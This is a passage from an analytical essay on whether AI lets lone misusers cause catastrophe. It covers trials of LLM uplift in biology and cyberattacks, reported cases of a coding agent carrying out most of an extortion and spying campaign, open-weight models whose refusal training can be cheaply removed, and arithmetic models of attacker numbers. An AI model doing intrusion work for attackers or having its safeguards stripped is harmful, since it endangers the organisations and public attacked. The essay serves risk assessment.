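The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, so they had to work out what to do and which supplies to use. The tasks were standard and together resembled part of a virologist's work. The developers' filters against dangerous questions were off, so refusals can't explain the outcome.

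Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

Some results suggested that AI helped. On one of the core tasks, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, which just misses the usual standard of significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with a slight hindrance or with more than a doubling, but they make a tenfold gain on such tasks very unlikely for these people with these models.

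The trial was too small to show much more than that. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, and outside forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

In the group without AI, about one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only search engines and videos. Inexperience is evidently not an absolute barrier, even without AI. But completing the sequence was still far from making a weapon, and the novices did not have to find a laboratory, buy supplies or hide their work. The organisers had also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

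Other laboratory evidence is more limited. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot study with ten, in which the results tended to favour the AI group but there were too few participants to be sure. UK AISI, by contrast, says that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no sample size or comparison group for these findings, and persistence may explain both the heavier use and the success. In the Boston trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success on the one task where enough people succeeded to check.

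### Why a high score may help so little

One reason is that experts write the benchmark questions, so the questions contain the right technical terms and the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has just failed may not know which details those are. A novice is also less likely than an expert to notice a bad answer, and may spend a week acting on it. Zhang's trial supports this explanation, since the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

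The medium also matters. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which is not very surprising for skills that people learn by watching someone else's hands. The models could read photographs, which might have offset some of video's advantage, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded one.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that the result proves tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, as many commentators concluded. Rodriguez and colleagues, working for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a decision that people could make entirely at a computer, followed by lab work. In the original analysis, 56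 people in the AI group had passed the first part and only 12 had completed the second, so poor manual skill seemed to have stopped the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent that the original count implied.

Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. Part of their apparent lack of skill was therefore due to bad answers, which newer models can improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly worded questions better.

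Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills, so relying on inexperience as a defence is risky. The Boston results partly support them, because more than half of the internet group managed a task that the organisers had expected to be hard for untrained people. But more than nine in ten people failed the full sequence, which supports the opposite view, and settling the question will probably take more trials. The skill needed also depends on the size of the attack, and the simplest forms of misuse may fall far short of civilisational devastation.

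### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

The participants in Boston began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. METR's account, written by one of the trial's organisers, describes the trial as a snapshot of mid-2025. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The results of such a trial also depend as much on the users as on the models. Users improve with practice, and other companies build tools that make models easier to use. METR concludes that the result should lower people's estimates of the risk somewhat, as it did for several experts, but that it may understate what the same models could do in the real world.

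No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of late 2026, so any estimate of what those models add is an extrapolation. Two results from 2026 help a little, but neither involved laboratory work.

In trials that Anthropic reported for its Claude Mythos Preview model, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training planned difficult and potentially dangerous work. Those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a significant difference, though the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This raises a different worry from help for novices, because trained biologists already have the hands-on skill. If they lacked something that can be written down, an AI model may supply it.

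The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices used AI to plan a high-harm biological task. About ten people used Reflection's new Beam model, and ten used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to write a plan, which graders checked for 14 necessary elements. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3, so most beginners had no usable plan even with access to a 2026 model. There was no group without AI, so the trial can't measure how much the models helped beyond what the internet offers. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

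The developers are more alarmed than one would expect from these numbers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it went further and wrote that models of this class "pose a substantial risk of uplift" to malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version describes one model in two configurations, and the public gets the one with extra safeguards. Such statements are weaker evidence than a trial, because a company has commercial reasons both to advertise its product's power and to play down its dangers. But the companies see test results that they do not publish in full, and their willingness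 to annoy paying customers with strict safeguards suggests that the concern is sincere.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. In each, scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to a biological threat, and Anthropic blocked them. This fits the idea that trained people may be the first to gain something dangerous from AI. The cases don't show that any of the scientists meant harm, since much legitimate research looks the same to an outside observer.

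In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the Boston trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They thought such a result would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Presumably they expected the remaining barriers to offset much of the gain, as in the made-up example above. A doubling is still a large change in a danger of this size, and it would come from a single trial result.

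As of late 2026, AI's advice seems to have become much better, and its help in a laboratory is probably larger than the 1.4 figure from mid-2025, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much larger.

### Software attacks

If the need for hands-on work and materials limits how much AI helps in biology, it should help most with tasks that require neither. For those tasks, the trials and the record of real attacks seem at first to conflict.

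*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools, and all were asked to carry out three simulated attacks from beginning to end. The effect of AI on completing the attacks was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everybody failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. AI helped mainly at the start, by giving novices the basic skills or the confidence to keep going. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, which slowed them down.

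Outside the laboratory, AI has already let a few people do the work of many. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and government bodies, and extort money from them. The agent did much of the intrusion and helped decide what to steal and how much to demand. Anthropic's investigators thought such an operation would previously have needed a team.

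Three months later Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions in each operation. If that is right, and if the human share stays the same, a team could run five to ten times as many operations as before. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model sometimes invented results and people had to check them. State-backed spies are not the misusers this argument is about, but a criminal gang could divide the work in the same way. Bengio and colleagues find growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks.

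The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the attackers on record seem to have known what they wanted and how to direct the work, whereas most of RAND's participants lacked the skill to supervise a long attack. On the evidence so far, AI multiplies a competent attacker's output more reliably than it makes a beginner competent.

That may be changing, because agents need less and less supervision. UK AISI measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need, and it estimates that the length a model can complete by itself was doubling about every eight months up to 2025. RAND's tests used models from before April 2026. That month, two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in this field that UK AISI had seen. Defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, so the net effect is harder to judge than the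 attackers' gain.

Stealing files from 17 organisations is nowhere near a global catastrophe. To reach Bostrom's threshold by software alone, an attacker would have to disable things that keep people alive, such as power and food distribution, in many countries at once and for a long time. No recorded attack, with or without AI, has come close. The cases in this section are still evidence that the need for a team, which has protected the world from many plots, can shrink quickly when the work is entirely digital.

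### Bringing other technologies forward

AI could also raise the danger even if no misuser uses it, by helping legitimate researchers invent dangerous things sooner.

The world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, because it takes decades to raise and train more scientists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total thinking work done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Each year, developers use about 4.5 times as much computation to train their leading models. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year, and improvements made after training add perhaps another factor of three. Together, these amount to more than a thirtyfold gain a year.

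If AI's contribution to research were only 1 per cent of the human contribution and grew twentyfold a year, the two would be equal in about eighteen months. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect the resulting dangers to include new biological weapons, swarms of drones and nanotechnology.

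One thought experiment about faster technological progress compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into one decade. About 200 days then separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of a bomb. People do not think or legislate ten times faster, so to them it is as if the century had passed at its normal speed while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This loss of time is what matters for the misuse argument. The world had decades to learn how to guard uranium and build inspection agencies. If a cheap means of mass destruction arrived during such a decade, there might be only months to develop safeguards against it.

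The argument's weak point is that research involves more than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be fastest in fields such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower where experiments are expensive or slow. If AI made all the thinking instantaneous but experiments still took half of a project's original time, the project would go only twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, the part that AI cannot speed up must take no more than a tenth of the original time.

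In molecular manufacturing, AI could do much of the software work that weapons made in a nanofactory would need, and could search for the few reactions that might work reliably in Drexler's dry machines. But simulations can't fully replace the experiments that the National Research Council found missing in 2006. Nobody knows whether the obstacle to a nanofactory is design or the chemistry itself. AI makes an early nanofactory more likely if the obstacle is design, but helps much less if it is chemistry.

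The companies and governments with the most computers would probably be the first to use a new technology, so faster invention would not by itself give one person access to it. The danger from a lone misuser depends on how long those companies and governments keep their advantage.

### From the best models to everyone's

For AI itself, that time is short, because open-weight models follow close behind the best models, which are closed. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, are public, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it in private. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can cheaply remove any training to refuse dangerous requests.

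UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at software attacks. The lag was about six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months by the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. This lag is a small margin to rely on. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, the best open model can manage tasks roughly 55 to 70 per cent as long as the best closed one can.

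Price is no obstacle. UK AISI reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on the closed models. On open models, it cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

The lag may not hold for other abilities or in the future. The measurement covers only software attacks, and UK AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. *BioTIER* (2026) cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that puts the lag in general capability at four months, but a general score is a poor guide to how much a model can help in a laboratory. It is also unclear whether open models will keep up after the large advances of April 2026. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights in July and found it well below the newest closed models at software attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of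 Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The lag may widen after each large advance and narrow again later.

Even a lag of a year or more before everyone has a capability would not keep it from misusers permanently, though the delay is useful if somebody uses it to prepare. Joy's worry about technologies that are hard to develop and easy to copy fits AI models better than it fitted biological weapons in 2000, because copying a file takes no skill and the copy is identical to the original.

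The lag also makes it harder to learn about a danger in time. METR argues that it can be tolerable to release a closed model before a full trial, since the company can tighten its safeguards if the trial turns out badly. Nobody can do this for weights already public. The Boston trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and its results came out six months after the last session. At the present lag, an equally capable open model may be available to download by the time a trial like that shows that a closed model is dangerous.

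## Why one misuser could be enough

People who say that one misuser is enough usually picture a single act whose effects spread around the world by themselves, such as releasing a plague or a self-copying machine. Catastrophe could also come from acts that each do only local damage, if enough people can commit them. No single misuser is enough in that case, but a technology that lets one person destroy a city may let hundreds of others do the same.

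### One act that spreads, or many that add up

Bostrom calls a world "Type-1" vulnerable if some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, given today's limited policing and governance, the few people willing to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves make its devastation extremely likely. If a single use does more damage, the technology can be harder to use and still meet this definition.

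Bostrom compares two imaginary technologies, each of which takes five semi-skilled people a year of work to use. The first produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably escape, so this might not amount to a Type-1 vulnerability, although an organisation with the resources of Al-Qaeda in 2001 would become much more dangerous. The second produces a biological agent that could kill billions after release at a single point. Only one team in the world would have to succeed, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. If "a few years" means an even chance within three, the risk is about 21 per cent a year.

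Some simple arithmetic shows how steep the trade-off is. Suppose that a million people are able to commit the act, and that a catastrophe means 1.2 billion deaths:

| Deaths from one act | Acts needed | Share of the million who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 120,000 | 12 per cent |
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 830 |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1.2 billion | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Nobody expects 12 per cent of any large group to become mass murderers. One in a million is much harder to rule out. (Attacks on cities might halve world output, Bostrom's other threshold, before they had killed 1.2 billion people, so the middle rows are only a rough guide.)

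The second route could still work if hydrogen bombs were easy to make. One person who could build them at home would find it very hard to carry hundreds of them to hundreds of cities without being caught. But Bostrom counts such a world as vulnerable because he finds it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. He appeals to the law of large numbers. If a randomly chosen person has even a small chance of wanting to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, a large enough population will almost certainly contain many who do.

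Chance matters more when a single attack could cause a catastrophe than when it would take many. If people act independently and the expected number of attacks is 1,000, the actual number will nearly always lie between 900 and 1,100, so whether the damage adds up to a catastrophe depends almost entirely on the average. If the expected number is one, there is a 37 per cent chance of no attack. A world exposed to a self-spreading weapon might therefore survive for a long time by luck.

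The routes also differ in how much warning they give. After the first home-made bomb, nearly every city would still be standing, and governments could take drastic measures. Bostrom points out that the explosion would also give everyone the idea, so it might lead to more attacks as well as more policing. A self-spreading weapon, however, could cause a catastrophe the first time someone used it successfully.

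Molecular manufacturing could open either route. Releasing a self-replicating machine into the wild would be a single act whose damage spreads, whereas the small weapons that worried Phoenix and Treder more would do local damage.

### The arithmetic of many actors

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, modelled the first route in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). His model uses only two quantities, the number of people able to end civilisation (*E*) and the probability that any one of them does so in a given year (*P*).

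The chance that one such person does not end civilisation this year is 1 − *P*. If all *E* people act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *P*) multiplied by itself *E* times. Over *y* years, the chance that civilisation survives is

S = (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median survival time is the value of *y* at which *S* falls to one half. For small *P*, it is very close to 0.69/(*EP*), where *EP* is the hazard rate. Doubling either the number of capable people, *E*, or each person's probability, *P*, therefore halves the median.

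If 10,000 people each have a one in ten million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the hazard rate is one in a thousand per year. The median time to a catastrophe is then about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1 per cent within about ten years and almost 10 per cent within a century. A risk of 1 per cent per decade is high when the whole of civilisation is at stake, even though each person is almost perfectly safe, with a one in 200,000 chance of causing the catastrophe in a fifty-year career.

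The median falls sharply if the number of capable people grows. At 2 per cent a year, *E* doubles every 35 years. The cumulative risk after *y* years is then roughly 0.001 × (1.02^*y* − 1)/0.02, which corresponds to an even chance of survival after about 135 years instead of 700. By then some 145,000 people could cause a catastrophe. The risk over the first decade hardly changes, at 1.1 per cent, but the risk over the first century rises from just under 10 per cent to 27 per cent. To cancel this growth, *P* would have to halve every 35 years.

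A few people are far more dangerous than the rest. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) shows that this complicates the model very little. As long as nobody's yearly probability is above about 10 per cent, you can replace *EP* with the sum of the individual probabilities. Someone three times as dangerous as average then counts as three average people.

The average person in a group can be a poor guide to the danger the group poses, because a single very dangerous person can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. Sotos supposes that ending civilisation takes a billion dollars, which 2,755 people and families had when he wrote. If each had a one in a million chance per year of doing it, the median time until someone did would be 251 years. If just one of them instead had a 15 per cent chance per year, the median would be 4.2 years.

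Sotos uses the same formula to argue that a machine more intelligent than any human would add little danger once many people could already end civilisation. With 3,000 capable people and a *P* of one in a million, the median is 231 years, and one more actor with the same *P* shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, one more shortens it by less than seven hours. This is correct if the machine is no more dangerous than each of the people. Sotos also considers a murderous machine with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, which he equates to 50,000 more people. But adding that machine to his 3,000 people would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. His conclusion holds only if tens of thousands of people get the means first, as he expects.

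### Estimating E

For his forecast, Sotos took the value of *E* from scientific publications. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people each wrote five or more articles indexed in the medical literature under "genetic techniques". If each of them had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until it ended would be 3.8 years.

Authorship is a poor proxy for the ability to cause a catastrophe. The index term covers a wide range of work, most of it unrelated to weapons. Many authors contributed statistics, supervision or money. Papers also come from teams, so having five papers does not show that someone could have done any of the work alone. In an interview for the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people have historically learned through something like an apprenticeship.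 A skilled technician who has never published may be more capable than a professor with a hundred papers. The count therefore misses some capable people, but probably includes far more people who lack the ability.

The historical record also counts against the estimate. With 180,000 capable people and a *P* of one in a million, the chance of getting from the end of 2015 to late 2026 without a catastrophe would have been about 14 per cent. Sotos thinks that one in a million is probably too low, and at one in 100,000 the chance would have been about three in a billion. So either far fewer people are capable, or they are far less inclined to use the ability. If only one in a thousand of the 180,000 were capable, *E* would be 180 and the median would be about 3,900 years at a *P* of one in a million. The calculation shows how the danger depends on *E* and *P*, but it can't be used to predict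 how long civilisation will last, because changing one assumption moves the median from about four years to about four thousand.

Cooper (2013) argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that any species able to build spacecraft will almost immediately use the same computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. This is the purest example of the first route, and the conclusion holds only if such a pathogen is possible and someone succeeds in making one.

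### Attempts that fail

Because Sotos counts only people who already know how to end civilisation, his *P* mainly measures whether they want to. He assumes that anyone who tries succeeds, which is the least realistic of his assumptions. Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* shows that it is easy to relax. If disasters happen at a rate λ per year and a fraction *p* of them are fatal, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*p*λ*t*). A world with a hundred attempts a year, of which one in 100,000 is fatal, is therefore as safe as one with a single attempt every thousand years that always works.

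Only a very small fraction of attacks might kill billions of people. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolate from earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism, which found that an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely. If this pattern continued without limit, about one attack in 35,000 would kill at least 1.2 billion people, and about one in 71,000 would kill more than five billion. At one attack a year, which they estimate is roughly the current rate, the median time to civilisational devastation would be about 24,000 years.

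Millett and Snyder-Beattie are right to call this extrapolation naive. No past attack comes near the upper end of the curve. The pattern also reflects the weapons past attackers had, and the fear is that future technology would make very large attacks a greater share of the total. The calculation is still a useful correction to Sotos, because most of a thousand people who want to kill everyone will fail, and a typical failure kills few people or none.

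The reasons attacks fail also affect who is most likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model an attack as a chain of independent steps that must all work. They assume that weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, such as governments, but in their model a powerful actor would still probably be behind a biological attack. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

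An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one, and that a weak actor has a 10 per cent chance of completing each step of an attack while a strong one has an 80 per cent chance. If the attack takes six steps, a weak actor succeeds one time in a million and a strong one about one time in four, so the strong actor is about 260 times as likely to be the source of a successful attack as all thousand weak ones together. If it takes only two steps, the weak actors are about sixteen times as likely to be the source. A tool that removes steps, as AI may do for some kinds of attack, therefore increases the total risk and also shifts it from a few actors whom intelligence agencies can watch to a large number whom they can't.

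Sandberg and Nelson also find that when the steps are unequal, the hardest one limits actors the most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, builds a strong objection on this. He argues that creating a biological agent with global consequences takes a deliberate and well-funded programme, and that people with few resources could not do it however malicious they were, even with help from very advanced AI. If he is right, *E* for this kind of catastrophe is closer to the number of governments than to the number of biologists, and intelligence agencies should look for a few large programmes instead of trying to control access for everyone.

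Montague offers a theoretical argument and says that data are lacking. The argument is persuasive if one step stays extremely hard no matter what tools people have. It would fail if someone completed that step and others could copy the result, because later misusers would not have to be powerful even if the first did. Joy thought dangerous knowledge would spread this way.

### People who do not act alone

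Sotos also assumes that people act independently, but they may not, since attackers copy one another, belong to the same movements and use the same leaked designs. Sandberg warns that a smooth survival curve can mislead when disasters are correlated, because it shows only the average over many possible histories.

Clustering has opposite effects on the two routes. Suppose a world averages one fatal act per century. If the acts are independent, 37 per cent of centuries pass without one. If they come in bunches of ten, averaging one bunch per thousand years, about 90 per cent do. If one act is enough to destroy a civilisation, the other nine in a bunch make no difference, so clustering improves its chance of survival as long as the average rate stays the same.

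Now suppose that a catastrophe takes 1,200 local attacks within a decade and that an average decade has 120. Attackers acting independently would almost never reach 1,200. But if copycats caused a wave of 1,200 attacks in one decade out of ten, with none in the others, the average would still be 120 and that decade would bring a catastrophe. Copycats could therefore matter most for weapons that do local damage. They can also make the first route more dangerous if a failed or partial attack inspires people who would otherwise have done nothing, because that also raises the average number of attacks.

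Another kind of dependence arises when one person can't do the work. Suppose an attack takes five specialists and one specialist in 10,000 is willing. A field of 100,000 would contain ten willing people, and five of them would have to find one another without approaching an informer. In Sotos's terms, *E* would then count teams, and there might be none. If software replaced four of the five specialists, each of the ten willing people could act alone. This would be a far larger change than any plausible growth in the field.

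There is also little reason to think that *P* stays constant as *E* grows. The first 10,000 people able to use a dangerous technology are likely to be trained professionals with careers to lose and colleagues who know them. The next million may include people no university or employer would have allowed into a laboratory, but they may also be less skilled. *P* could therefore rise or fall as access widens, and multiplying an *E* for the general public by a *P* for professionals could give an estimate that is far too high or far too low.

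### When nobody knows the odds

Even if *P* were constant, nobody would know its value, and the forecast depends on whether that uncertainty is about individuals or about everyone at once. If people differ and the differences average out across a large group, only the total matters, as in Sotos's calculation. But if the unknown is something that affects everybody, such as how hard the technology is to use, each possible value of *P* describes a different possible world. In some of these worlds, nearly everyone is harmless and civilisation lasts a long time.

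Suppose *E* is 10,000, the period is 1,000 years, and *P* is equally likely to be one in a billion or two in ten million. Civilisation has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the period in the first case and about 14 per cent in the second, so its overall chance is the average, about 56 per cent. Averaging the two values of *P* before applying the formula gives only 37 per cent. This second method is wrong because a civilisation can be destroyed only once, so each further increase in *P* lowers the chance of survival by less.

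Economists and psychologists see the same effect when they study delayed rewards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou, in which someone who is unsure how likely a promised reward is to vanish each year should average over the possible rates. For a certain spread of rates, the chance that the reward is still there after time *t* is exactly 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the average rate. This curve falls much more slowly than an exponential. With an average hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 9 per cent on Sozou's curve and less than one in 20,000 on the exponential. *the discount rate is not zero* summarises a similar conclusion about interest rates by the climate economist Martin Weitzman, that the lowest plausible rate dominates the average over long periods.

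This is good news mainly for the distant future. Over the next ten years, the risk in the example above is about 1 per cent by either method, so uncertainty about *P* is no reason to worry less about the present decade. It is a reason not to infer that a small constant risk, repeated for long enough, makes catastrophe certain. For people who had survived the 1,000 years, the probability that they lived in the safer of the two worlds would have risen from 50 to 88 per cent.

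The effect undermines Sotos and Cooper's most dramatic claim, that the misuse of biotechnology explains why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Sotos calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, the number of civilisations would have halved 80 times, leaving only one in 10²⁴. But this assumes that every civilisation faces the same hazard rate. If the rates varied between civilisations as in Sozou's curve, with an average of one in a thousand per year, nearly 2 per cent would still exist after the same period, about 55,000 years. That is far too many to explain why we see none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to resolve the puzzle.

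A simpler answer in the same paper is that humanity could quite easily be alone in the observable universe, given how uncertain scientists are about how often life and intelligence arise. If so, self-destruction isn't needed to explain the silence, and the silence gives no support to pessimism about human survival. The case for worrying about a single misuser has to rest on what people on Earth can do.

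### Well-meaning people who go ahead

None of this arithmetic requires anyone to be malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want the common good but judge independently whether some action would serve it. Each can go ahead without the others' consent. The action is in fact harmful, and each person has a small chance *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. With *N* people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

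1 − (1 − p)^N.

If 100 people each have a 1 per cent chance of making this mistake, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will. One mistake is enough, even if the other 99 people judge correctly. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when people have no general bias towards action. In the model, each person's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single person then wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person does so rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The average estimate of a large group may be very accurate, but the most optimistic member decides what happens, and the larger the group,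 the more mistaken that member is likely to be.

Australia's rabbits are an example of how one person's local act can cause widespread damage. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have released wild rabbits there, but hardly any did. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, believing that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants spread on their own and destroyed large areas of farmland, and the people who had held back could not undo it.

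The secret of the hydrogen bomb is another example. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how the bomb works, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy kept nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that this was a mistake, but it shows that a secret lasts only as long as the person most in favour of publishing it can be persuaded not to.

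The 63 per cent figure assumes that the 100 people make errors independently. If they all relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and if their errors always coincided, the chance that anyone went ahead would be only 1 per cent. Real groups lie somewhere in between. The figure also applies to one decision, whereas Sotos's *P* is a probability per year, so the two can't simply be added.

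These people mean well, so they may accept a remedy that would be useless against a murderer. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. For example, they can share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California produced guidelines the following year.

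People who can't communicate can each ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour. If everyone else with the same ability has considered the action and held back, that is evidence that the optimist is mistaken. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, two people should each go ahead only if the apparent benefit is more than 0.54 times the typical error in estimating it, and four people only if the benefit is at least as large as that error. Someone who knows that many others have declined, and still goes ahead with something that could kill millions without asking why, is making a reckless misjudgement that counts as misuse rather than an innocent mistake.

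One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most officials who could have done the same presumably disagreed with him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They add that scholars in earlier centuries may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did some good, whereas modern science rewards whoever publishes first. The objection is much weaker when a mistake might spread across the world than when it is easy to correct, since no later success by another maverick would make up for a worldwide mistake.

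Publication can also link the curse to Sotos's model. Suppose ten people know how to cause a global catastrophe, and each has a one in ten million chance per year of doing it. The hazard rate is then one in a million per year. Now suppose one of the ten publishes the method in good faith, perhaps to help others work on a defence, and 10,000 people become able to use it. The hazard rate rises to one in a thousand per year, although nobody has become more malicious.

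## How many people would want to do it and be able to

The figure of one in a million recurs in this debate, although nobody has measured it. Sotos gave each capable person a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, which adds up to one in 20,000 over a fifty-year career. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and that no threat of punishment would stop these people. Bostrom's figure is a share of the population at a given time rather than a yearly rate, and one in a million is about 8,000 people out of eight billion.

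### Bostrom's case

Bostrom expects some small fraction of people to choose any given act, however reckless, immoral or self-defeating, because human beings vary so much. The motives he gives for mass destruction include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, mental illness and the wish to see what would happen.

These motives differ greatly in what they would lead a person to do. An extortionist profits from a believable threat and usually gains nothing by carrying it out. Someone who is merely curious might press a button but would be unlikely to spend three years in a secret laboratory first. The number of willing people therefore probably grows as the act becomes easier, so the danger could rise faster than the number of capable people.

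Ordinary crime offers a rough check on the figure. The Violence Project, an American research group, has counted about 200 mass public shootings in the United States since 1966 in which the attacker killed at least four people. Most adults there could get a gun, and most of the killers died or went to prison for a very long time. The population averaged about 270 million over that period, so there was one attacker a year for every 80 million people, or about one in 1.3 million over sixty years of adult life.

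Bostrom's figure therefore looks reasonable as an estimate of how many people will murder strangers and ruin themselves in the process, while Sotos's yearly rate is about eighty times too high. But the comparison with shooters could overstate the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe, because many shooters wanted to kill particular people and might have had no use for a weapon that killed everyone. It could also miss people who could never shoot anybody but might release something whose victims they would never see. Bostrom's one in a million also refers to people who would each destroy a city, which is a smaller aim than ending civilisation.

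### Many deaths or everyone's

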